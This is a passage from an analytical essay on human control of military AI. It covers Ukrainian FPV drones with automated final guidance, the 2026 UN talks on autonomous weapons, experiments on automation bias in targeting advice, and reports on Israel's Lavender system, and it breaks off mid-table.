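Hawley had campaigned for better training, so he is not a neutral judge of whether the Army provided enough. But J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, independently reached a similar conclusion. After a later test, he reported that Patriot had become so complex that it required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when operators faced unscripted events they had not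 trained for.

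## Ukraine's drone pilots and the automated final approach

Like the Patriot crews, Ukraine's drone pilots work within reach of the enemy, but they can see the people they kill. Many fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft loaded with explosives that a pilot steers into the target through the drone's camera. *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) traces these drones to a shortage of artillery ammunition in 2023 and puts Ukraine's production capacity at more than eight million a year. *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (Kyiv Post, 2026) gives official figures of 819,737 successful, video-confirmed strikes by FPV and bomber drones in 2025. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) cites former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov's claim that drones now make 95 per cent of battlefield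 strikes.

### Remote but not safe

Like the Predator crews in Nevada, FPV pilots kill through a screen, but they work close to the front and the enemy hunts them. Since 2024, the elite Russian drone unit Rubicon has attacked Ukrainian forces well behind the front line. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, and that wounded soldiers now wait one to three days for evacuation. Ukraine does not disclose its pilots' casualties. New pilots go to the front after an intensive 15-day course, according to *‘Drone operators are hunted. You feel it from your first day’*.

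This danger removes one objection to remote killing. Some of the American diarists were ashamed of fighting without risk to themselves, and Ukrainian pilots have no such reason for shame. But they have much less time to watch their targets than the Americans had. An FPV pilot may find a soldier and kill him within seconds, and the drone's own video ends when it explodes. The pilot may see the man's face but know nothing else about him. Coeckelbergh's "empathic bridging" depends on watching someone for a long time, so it is unlikely to develop here.

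### How pilots talk about killing

No researcher seems to have studied these pilots as Campo studied American crews, so most of the evidence comes from journalists. The pilots' accounts vary widely. Nine top pilots at a competition in May 2026 said that they slept well and saw their hits as necessary defence, according to Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026). Another pilot, whom Kyiv Post calls Hitman, squeezed a bicycle horn whenever he destroyed an armoured vehicle or a rocket launcher. In *'In war you can't start over'*, Ward interviewed three servicewomen, who rejected the comparison with a video game and described making decisions in seconds and the emotional weight of seeing the battlefield from above.

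The type of drone may affect how crews behave. The Times' *Inside Ukraine’s deadly drone war* describes crews of large Vampire drones working through precise instructions before dropping bombs at night. FPV teams, by contrast, shouted as they attacked. In one strike, the co-pilot urged the pilot on while a Russian soldier who had heard the drone stood up in his foxhole and grabbed his rifle. The drone's camera recorded the last second of his life. The shouting shows that the team was excited during the attack, but not what they felt that night or a year later.

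Danger does not necessarily make a pilot more reluctant to kill. In the Washington Examiner's *Russia’s drone invasion and the grim realities of remote combat*, a pilot named O'Brien says he feels less fear at a screen than in a gunfight, although artillery and drones hit his position. He also says he feels "no compunction" about killing a man who is running for his life, even one throwing his rifle away. Throwing away a rifle can signal surrender, and the laws of war forbid attacking someone who has clearly surrendered.

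Soldiers can understand their victims' fear and still use it against them. In the BBC's *They escaped Ukraine's front lines. The sound of drones followed them*, Nazar Bokhii, a Ukrainian soldier who lost both hands and an eye to a Russian FPV drone, said his own unit had used the sound of its drones to frighten Russian soldiers into exposed positions. "We were the side that caused fear with sound," he said.

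Bandura would probably classify "necessary defence" as moral justification, but the phrase may simply be accurate, since these pilots are fighting an invader. In Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* (2024), an operator named Pip reasoned that each kill left one fewer Russian to threaten Ukraine's defences. The army also encourages crews to keep count, through a scheme that awards drone units points for kills (Army Technology, 2026). Points could make killing feel like a game, but none of these reports compares units before and after the scheme began.

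All this evidence is thin. The nine pilots were at the competition because they were unusually good, and anyone too damaged by the work to continue would not have been there. Soldiers who speak to the press during a war have reason to sound resolute, and reporters have an incentive to quote the most striking remarks. The interviews also took place while the pilots were still fighting, and distress can appear much later.

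Research on other drone crews is an uncertain guide to Ukraine's FPV pilots, even apart from the health surveys of American crews. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* that ordinary soldiers' trauma comes mainly from threats to their own lives, while drone operators' trauma comes mainly from guilt over what they have done. FPV pilots are exposed to both. The review also reports more guilt and shame among operators who carry out strikes than among those who only watch, which bears on whether automation would help.

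### Why software took over the last stretch

A drone piloted until impact needs a working radio link and a skilled pilot. Russia jams the links, and Ukraine is short of people. When Fedorov became defence minister, he disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and two million men were evading mobilisation. According to The Cipher Brief, front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have. Fedorov wanted to take drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly from anywhere in the country and eventually by making the drones fully autonomous.

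Automated final guidance is a smaller step. The pilot flies the drone towards the target by hand and marks the target on the screen. Software on the drone then looks for the marked object in each new camera image and adjusts the motors to keep flying towards it. The drone can therefore finish the attack if the link to the pilot fails.

The table compares this with flying by hand.

| Situation | Who steers | Can the pilot stop the attack? | What usually happens |
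|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, link working | The pilot | Yes | Depends on the pilot's skill |
| By hand, link lost | Nobody | No | The drone misses |
| Guidance on, link working | Software | Only if the design lets the pilot take back control | The drone completes the attack |
| Guidance on, link lost | Software | No | The drone completes the attack |

Once guidance is on and the link has failed, the pilot cannot turn the drone away, switch to another target or respond to a surrender. If the video has gone too, the pilot cannot see a civilian approach or check that the software is still following the right vehicle. This period may be short, since a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. Even so, the Ukrainian pilot loses the chance to steer the weapon away, which a Reaper crew in principle still has after launching a missile.

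A pilot cannot stop a jammed drone, with or without automated guidance. Before guidance, however, jamming usually made the attack fail, which protected anyone near the target, including people the pilot had targeted by mistake. A guided drone continues its attack unless something stops it.

These drones are hard to place on the scale of automation because the pilot is in the loop when choosing the target but out of it during the final approach. Parasuraman's four stages describe the arrangement better because they separate selecting a decision, which the pilot still does, from carrying it out, which the software takes over.

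### What the hit rates measure

The best-known reliability figures come from a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, an article in The Decoder, summarises the report's findings. Automated guidance raised the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so crews often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. One company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100, and the most widely used system can follow a target moving at 80 kilometres an hour.

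Ukraine's use of AI-enhanced drones is growing quickly from a low base. In 2024 its forces bought 10,000 of them, about 0.5 per cent of that year's drone production. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports a tenfold increase in successful strikes with AI guidance since the start of 2026. Brave1 is the defence technology cluster that ran the tests with the ministry. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) says the forces now use more than 70 systems that rely on AI and machine vision to strike targets.

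In the September tests, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving target more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if its drone hit the target in at least two of three attempts. Six of the seven companies passed, and the organisers recommended their modules for purchase.

Three attempts are too few to establish that any one module is reliable, because a module that hits its target only half the time would have an even chance of passing. If all seven modules were that poor, there would be only a one-in-16 chance of six or more passing, so the group as a whole is probably better than that. The pass mark counted only hits on the intended target, so it did not measure how often the software would choose correctly between a military truck and a farmer's truck driving past each other.

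A higher hit rate also makes mistakes more deadly. If a pilot marks the wrong person at a hit rate of 15 per cent, the drone will probably miss, and the crew will look at the person again when it sends the next one. At 75 per cent, the first drone will probably kill him. But crews also need fewer drones at the higher rate, so fewer miss and land around the target, where they might hurt bystanders.

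Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, explained that the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand a situation as an operator does. Another expert interviewed there warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians. He expected to need operators for some time, if only to guide a drone to the right area before it searches for a target by itself.

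A drone that searches for its own target does much more than guide itself on the final approach. In April 2026 The Decoder reported CSIS's finding that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield could independently find, select and attack targets. By December this was less clear. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. This capability does not establish that the drones used against Kyiv selected their own targets.

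### Would automation spare the pilots?

Supporters of automation argue first that a government has a duty to use technology that can take soldiers out of danger. That argument is very strong when a brigade loses most of its pilots in a week. Final guidance alone helps somewhat by reducing the number of flights crews need and how long they depend on the link, but they still have to get the drone near its target. Flying from another part of the country would protect them far more, but it would also put them in the position of the American crews.

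Automation might also protect pilots from moral harm, since the software, not the pilot, would steer the drone into the man in the foxhole. Berberian's experiment gives this some support, but Caspar's participants felt no less responsible when a device delivered the shocks they had ordered. A pilot who marks a man and lets the drone complete the approach is in a similar position. Automation that chooses the target might relieve the pilot of more guilt, but by taking the decision away from the pilot.

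The handover could also cause another kind of moral injury, from failing to prevent a death. If the video outlasts the control link, a pilot could watch a child walk towards the marked vehicle and be unable to intervene. If the video fails as well, the pilot may never learn who died. Neither experience appears in these interviews, so this is a prediction. The pilot may also be blamed. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* uses "moral crumple zone" for the way responsibility for a system's failure tends to fall on the nearest operator.

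For the people near the target, the case against automation is that it removes the last chance to stop an attack. Nobody has published a count of how often FPV pilots break off an attack, so it is hard to say how much that chance matters. O'Brien's remark suggests that some pilots would not use it even when they should. But it has some value, because soldiers can surrender to a machine only if someone watching through it is able to hold fire. In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a position using only drones and ground robots, and that the Russians there had surrendered. A drone that has lost its link cannot respond to a surrender unless its designers built it to recognise one.

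Designers could make a drone turn away whenever it loses contact. That would restore the old default, but Russian jamming would again defeat the attack, and preventing that is much of the reason for installing guidance. Any rule requiring that a pilot be able to stop the drone until impact would have the same military disadvantage.

An article in The Cipher Brief suggests that commanders should decide for each kind of mission where people need to keep control. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each attack, and waiting for approval during a mass raid could lead to deaths. Hitting an unmanned drone also raises fewer moral problems than hitting a person. The article expresses more concern about Avengers, a Ukrainian program that identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds around the clock. People still validate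 the targets, but at that rate it would take many reviewers to give each one more than a glance.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Negotiators have discussed similar questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, they agreed to start developing rules on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has two years to produce a text and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

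Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Many other governments wanted more. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a United Nations committee the month before. But Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

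The experts will start from a report that an earlier group adopted in September. It requires human control and judgement, but governments disagree about what that means. Türkiye's delegate said the text does not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide on the form of control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, predictability or reliability.

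Ukraine's guided drones may fall outside the rules. The report's working definition covers weapons that can themselves identify, select and engage targets. The group's chair explained that this includes a weapon that picks objects from a general category, such as tanks, as distinct from a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen. On that reading, a drone that can only follow the vehicle its pilot marked would probably not count as autonomous. A drone that can also find its own targets might count even when a pilot has marked one, because the definition depends on what a system can do.

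The stricter limits proposed in ICRC (2026) would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and allow others to attack only objects that are military by nature. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told reporters that better technology could not make it acceptable for an algorithm to determine who lives or dies. Her objection applies more clearly to a drone that searches for soldiers by itself than to one that loses contact a few seconds after a pilot has chosen a particular soldier.

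Governments also have not settled when a person must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of earlier talks asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects and engages a target. If governments accept this, a commander could satisfy the rules by setting a search area and a type of target in advance. But drones that finish an attack after losing their link could not comply with a rule that a person must be able to intervene until impact, even when a pilot has chosen the target.

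## Experiments on AI advice about whom to target

Requiring a person to judge each target protects people only if that person sometimes overrules the software and is right to do so. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, observes that legal and ethical scholars often assume officers will simply defer to the software, which would be automation bias. Other research has found algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. In several recent experiments, students, members of the public and soldiers identified or approved targets with machine advice, and the results include evidence of both tendencies.

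### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that simulated drone strikes, one with 135 students and one with 423 American adults online. Each person sent a drone to 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the person had to remember which symbol it had carried. They answered and rated their confidence, a robot agreed or disagreed, they answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

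Before the task, the researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also said that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice. The robot said it could analyse such pictures but might make mistakes. It actually analysed nothing and disagreed with half of the answers at random. Participants did not find out during the task whether they or the robot had been right.

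| Measure | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final decisions on firing that went against the first answer, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

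The robot's appearance made little difference. Students changed their answers about as often for a projection as for a life-size humanoid in the room. Online, participants changed 65.1 per cent of the answers contradicted by a machine that communicated only through a text box, compared with 67.9 per cent for an animated humanoid. Confidence in the original answer mattered more. Students who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. People were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

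Everyone in these experiments formed a view before seeing the robot's advice, which is a common proposal for keeping human judgement independent. Most still gave up that view when the robot contradicted them. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate for longer before they receive advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but nobody tried them on the drone task.

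### When it makes sense to give way

Changing one's mind is not always a mistake. Suppose that a person is right with probability *p*, an adviser is right with probability *a*, and their errors are unrelated. If they disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the adviser is

*a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *a*)]

This is more than one half whenever *a* is greater than *p*. So if both kinds of error are equally bad, people should defer to an adviser who is more accurate than they are. An adviser who was right 90 per cent of the time would be right in 78 per cent of disagreements with the average student in the drone task. The robot was right half the time overall, so it would have been right in 28 per cent of those disagreements.

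Participants could not know this. The online adults rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and anyone who believed that had good reason to switch. But the belief was mistaken, and it rested on little more than the robot's introduction and a practice round in which the researchers had programmed it to agree. The experiment also cannot show that people trusted the robot because it was a machine, since nobody received advice from a human, and a confident human might have changed just as many minds.

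### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compared machine advice with human advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, with about 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Respondents had to tell from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten more rounds, with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser then made a recommendation, and the person could keep or change their answer.

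The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They also randomly varied whether the advice was correct. People changed their answers in 23 per cent of rounds with advice. About half of the advice would have contradicted their first answers, so they changed their answers in a little under half of the disagreements.

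People with a competent adviser may, if anything, have followed its advice too rarely. They averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, where guessing would have given 2.5, even though they had no time limit and could see the whole aircraft.

Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI with a short quiz and questions about their familiarity with AI and experience of using it. The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with some and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overrate how much they know.

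The curve is shallow, and other differences between the groups might explain it because researchers cannot randomly assign people a background in AI. It also includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a high rate does not necessarily indicate automation bias. Another result is better evidence of whether knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes made on AI advice were improvements for those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those who knew a lot.

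People changed their answers most often for the human analyst when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn think people may regard even an unfinished program as better than a half-trained analyst.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It looks for bias only in the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

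Cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of easy rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These appear to be percentages of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct. In the researchers' statistical model, the rates for rounds with wrong advice are about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

The real gap between cadets and the public may be wider, because wrong advice in a yes-or-no task can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, and the public 52 per cent. If each group did as well in the easy rounds as in practice, wrong advice misled cadets in about one in ten of the cases where it could have, and the public in about one in three.

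Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This figure probably does not measure aversion. Only about half of the advice was correct, so people would have had to reject roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, the figure includes many rounds in which people were already right and had nothing to change when the software agreed with them. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

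The researchers think that West Point's training in AI and military decisions may have made cadets less prone to bias, but say they cannot prove it. Testing this would require training some cadets and not others. The cadets also differed from the public sample in many other ways. They all attended one American academy that selects its students, and 72 per cent were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample. The public had answered in 2022, when far fewer people had used AI chatbots. The gap in bias between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, age, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. But background in AI did not itself predict who would follow wrong advice, so if West Point's training helped, it may have done so by teaching cadets to check carefully rather than by teaching them about AI.

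Skitka and colleagues found that training reduced errors of commission but not of omission. The aircraft task could produce only errors of commission, because participants could see and check every wrong recommendation. Even if training explains the cadets' results, they might still overlook a threat that the software failed to point out.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had extensive testing and training (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they read that it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). The description made little difference to the young members of the public. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as evidence of well-calibrated trust. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, so it gave the cadets no grounds for trusting one adviser more than another. An officer who relies on a manufacturer's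 claims about testing would be in the same position if those claims were false.

### Soldiers who trusted software less

The largest experiments with soldiers found aversion to AI advice. In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), researchers built a close copy of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes what appears to be the same project. Its central question was whether soldiers would defer more to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or rely more on human analysts.

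Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The study found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky warns against drawing firm conclusions from one study.

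Comparing approval rates shows which source soldiers prefer, but not how well they catch mistakes. Suppose they approve 90 per cent of strikes that a human proposes and 80 per cent of those that software proposes. They would show aversion to the software but might still approve far too many strikes from both. To find out, researchers would need to include recommendations they knew were wrong and count how many the soldiers approved.

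Some of this aversion may also be reasonable. An officer can ask a colleague where a report came from and how sure they are, but may have no way to question a program. It also makes sense to want more evidence when more bystanders are present. When participants received more detailed information, the gap between human and software disappeared. Features explaining the AI's recommendations also led to more thoughtful evaluations, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). However, Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

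An Australian experiment found no sign that advice affected soldiers' decisions. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 officer cadets in 2024 for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* The cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which an unknown person appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone. The cadets could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those produced by object-recognition software.

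The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets chose correctly. In one of the two sets of clips, cadets were much less likely to choose correctly when the person was carrying a camera rather than a rifle. A correct label might have saved someone with a camera, so ignoring the software can also do harm.

Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may have led the cadets to ignore them. The researchers also think that people may trust their own eyes more than unfamiliar software. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The labels also only named objects, so the cadets had no recommendation to shoot that they could follow or resist.

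### Moral advice from a robot

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied advice about how to weigh lives against each other, whereas the experiments above studied advice about facts or whether to approve a particular strike. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked on command exercises with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The assistant was a robot with a human-like face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

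Each cadet then considered an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about six million total deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about four million. After the cadets chose, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. After they chose again, it advised them to protect civilians instead, and they made a final choice.

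| Response | Robot adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choice after the first advice | 20 of 41 | 10 of 21 |
| Of those, changed again after the opposite advice | 18 of 20 | 10 of 10 |

The robot influenced cadets as much as the person did, so this is not evidence of aversion. But the groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. It also had no control group of cadets who answered three times without advice. Some people may change an answer just because someone asks the question again, and an adviser who recommends one thing and then the opposite makes it fairly clear that the researchers are looking for a change.

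Of the 30 cadets who changed their position after the first advice, 16 ended at their original position and 14 at a new one. The advice contained no new facts, so it seems to have changed which consideration they were thinking about most. Tossell and colleagues recommend that systems that give moral advice present competing values together. An officer shown only the number of soldiers a strike might save, for example, would have to remember unprompted that a family lives next door.

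### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement has to do with how good people's own evidence was.

| Experiment | The person's own evidence | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Memory of a picture shown for 0.65 seconds | Most people gave way |
| Horowitz and Kahn | A partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer | People gave way in a little under half of disagreements |
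| Kahn and colleagues, easier rounds | The same kind of picture, with enough visible to check the advice | Wrong advice changed few cadets' answers |
| Dobos and colleagues | About 20 seconds of video | No detectable effect |

People tended to follow the machine when they had little other information, and to rely on their own judgment when they could see the answer. This is only a pattern across different tasks and groups, but it fits the formula for disagreements, since *p* is high for a person who can see a rifle and low for one trying to remember a symbol.

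Expertise may work in the same way, since skilled people have more reason to trust their own answers. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for people who got no practice questions right. But skill at recognising aircraft would not help an officer who sees only a name and a score on a screen. Experienced officers who approve such a target might therefore behave more like Holbrook's students than the West Point cadets.

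Shereshevsky suggests that people become reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. The Israeli results support this, because the gap between human and software grew with the expected collateral damage. But Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot in a task the researchers had presented as a matter of children's lives. High stakes may make people want to be right without making them trust their own judgment. In both studies, people were more cautious when following the machine meant killing, so software advice may more easily dissuade an officer from a justified strike than persuade them to carry out a wrong one.

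The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers more often in harder rounds, by about three or four percentage points. Those rounds had shorter time limits but also hid more of the aircraft, so it is impossible to tell which mattered. Holbrook's participants saw each picture only briefly but could take as long as they liked to answer. A hurried officer has less chance to gather evidence, so we might expect more reliance on software. But the tired students in the Florida drone simulation came to follow the software too rarely, so a tired or overloaded officer may respond differently from a hurried one.

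The distinction between factual and moral advice matters mainly for how the advice could be corrected. Further evidence can show that software mistook a farmer for a fighter, but no test of accuracy can show how many bystanders' lives a fighter's death is worth. A targeting decision usually involves both questions. An estimate of civilian deaths can look purely factual even when the system has a built-in limit on acceptable deaths, so an officer may check the estimate carefully without ever questioning the limit.

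### Choices without consequences

Holbrook and colleagues decided at random when the robot would disagree, so its disagreement must have caused most of the reversals. Such a strong effect in a simulation is a good reason to look for it in a headquarters. But nobody died if participants in these experiments chose wrongly, so the percentages may not carry over, and it is hard to predict whether they would be higher or lower.

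Real consequences might make people check more carefully, but they would also add pressures that these experiments mostly left out. An officer may have soldiers under fire, a superior on the phone who wants a strike, and reason to fear blame if a target they rejected later kills someone. Dobos and colleagues gave their cadets only imaginary comrades to protect. The West Point cadets received a small course credit for finishing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. Soldiers who know that researchers are studying their judgement may also take more care than they would on an ordinary shift.

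The advice in the drone and aircraft tasks was wrong about half the time, and each person received it no more than 12 times. An armed force would be unlikely to keep a system that unreliable, and officers may use a better one for months. In the 1993 complacency experiment, the harm from working with a consistent computer appeared only after the first ten minutes, so a short experiment could understate how much officers would rely on a system that is usually right. Researchers could estimate this reliance more accurately by inserting known errors into a long training exercise, about as often as the system makes them.

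Even that would not measure the effect of having many more targets. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that armed forces have never had to attack everything the law allows, and that they often held back simply because they could not find or strike every target. Shereshevsky writes that human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. Even officers who caught every mistake could then approve far more lawful destruction than before. This argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

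## The Lavender target lists in Gaza

Accounts of Israel's war in Gaza describe both problems, with officers missing mistakes and the number of targets surging. The war began after Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023. In April 2024, *‘Lavender’*, an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham, reported the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets. It appeared in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of the account. As RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out, outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

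### How Lavender scored people

According to the officers, Lavender learned from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. It then looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people, and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. People set the score above which someone became a potential target.

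A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a machine like Lavender without naming it. Its examples of suspicious behaviour include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) argues that people in a devastated territory do these things to survive, but adds that Lavender's inputs are not fully known. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

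The IDF told the Guardian, which published the same testimony, that it does not use any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. This denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture of which Abraham obtained footage and slides. In the lecture, the colonel who headed Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a program that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The unit ranked the results and set a threshold, although the colonel stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture supports the officers' description of the software, but it does not show how carefully anyone checked the results.

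### Twenty seconds for each name

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Staff had to gather evidence of each target's rank, find the address and establish when the target was there. After 7 October the army treated every member of Hamas's military wing as a target who could be bombed at home. Officers at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the system had marked someone.

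For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was whether the person was a man. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. checked this, apparently by listening to the person's voice. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice probably meant a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked dozens a day. If the person was a man, B. had permission to bomb him, subject to an estimate of civilian deaths.

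The 20-second figure comes from one officer, B., who was estimating his own work. The Guardian's version, reproduced in Magzter's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, attributes it to a different officer. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who has studied Lavender with the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock, calls 20 seconds the maximum for every target, but B.'s remark cannot support that.

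B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The check could not catch these mistakes, because the reviewer would stop on hearing a woman, such as the target's wife, but approve on hearing a man, such as his brother. When Lavender had wrongly marked a man, the check therefore missed the error close to 100 per cent of the time, however carefully the reviewer listened.

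The way soldiers checked targets may have varied. TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death* relays a Washington Post investigation in which soldiers described matching photographs of people inside their homes with Lavender's records. That would confirm a person's identity better than a voice could, but it would not test whether Lavender had marked him correctly.

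The military gave its fullest account of the process in autumn 2026, after the release of *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor in which 24 Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff describe their work. JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* quotes a military source on the stages of approval, and Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’* summarises the military's ten-page response. The table compares these statements and the 2024 reply with what Abraham's sources said.

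| Step | Officers' account | Military's account |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a person | A high enough score makes someone a potential target | Inclusion in the database does not make anyone a target |
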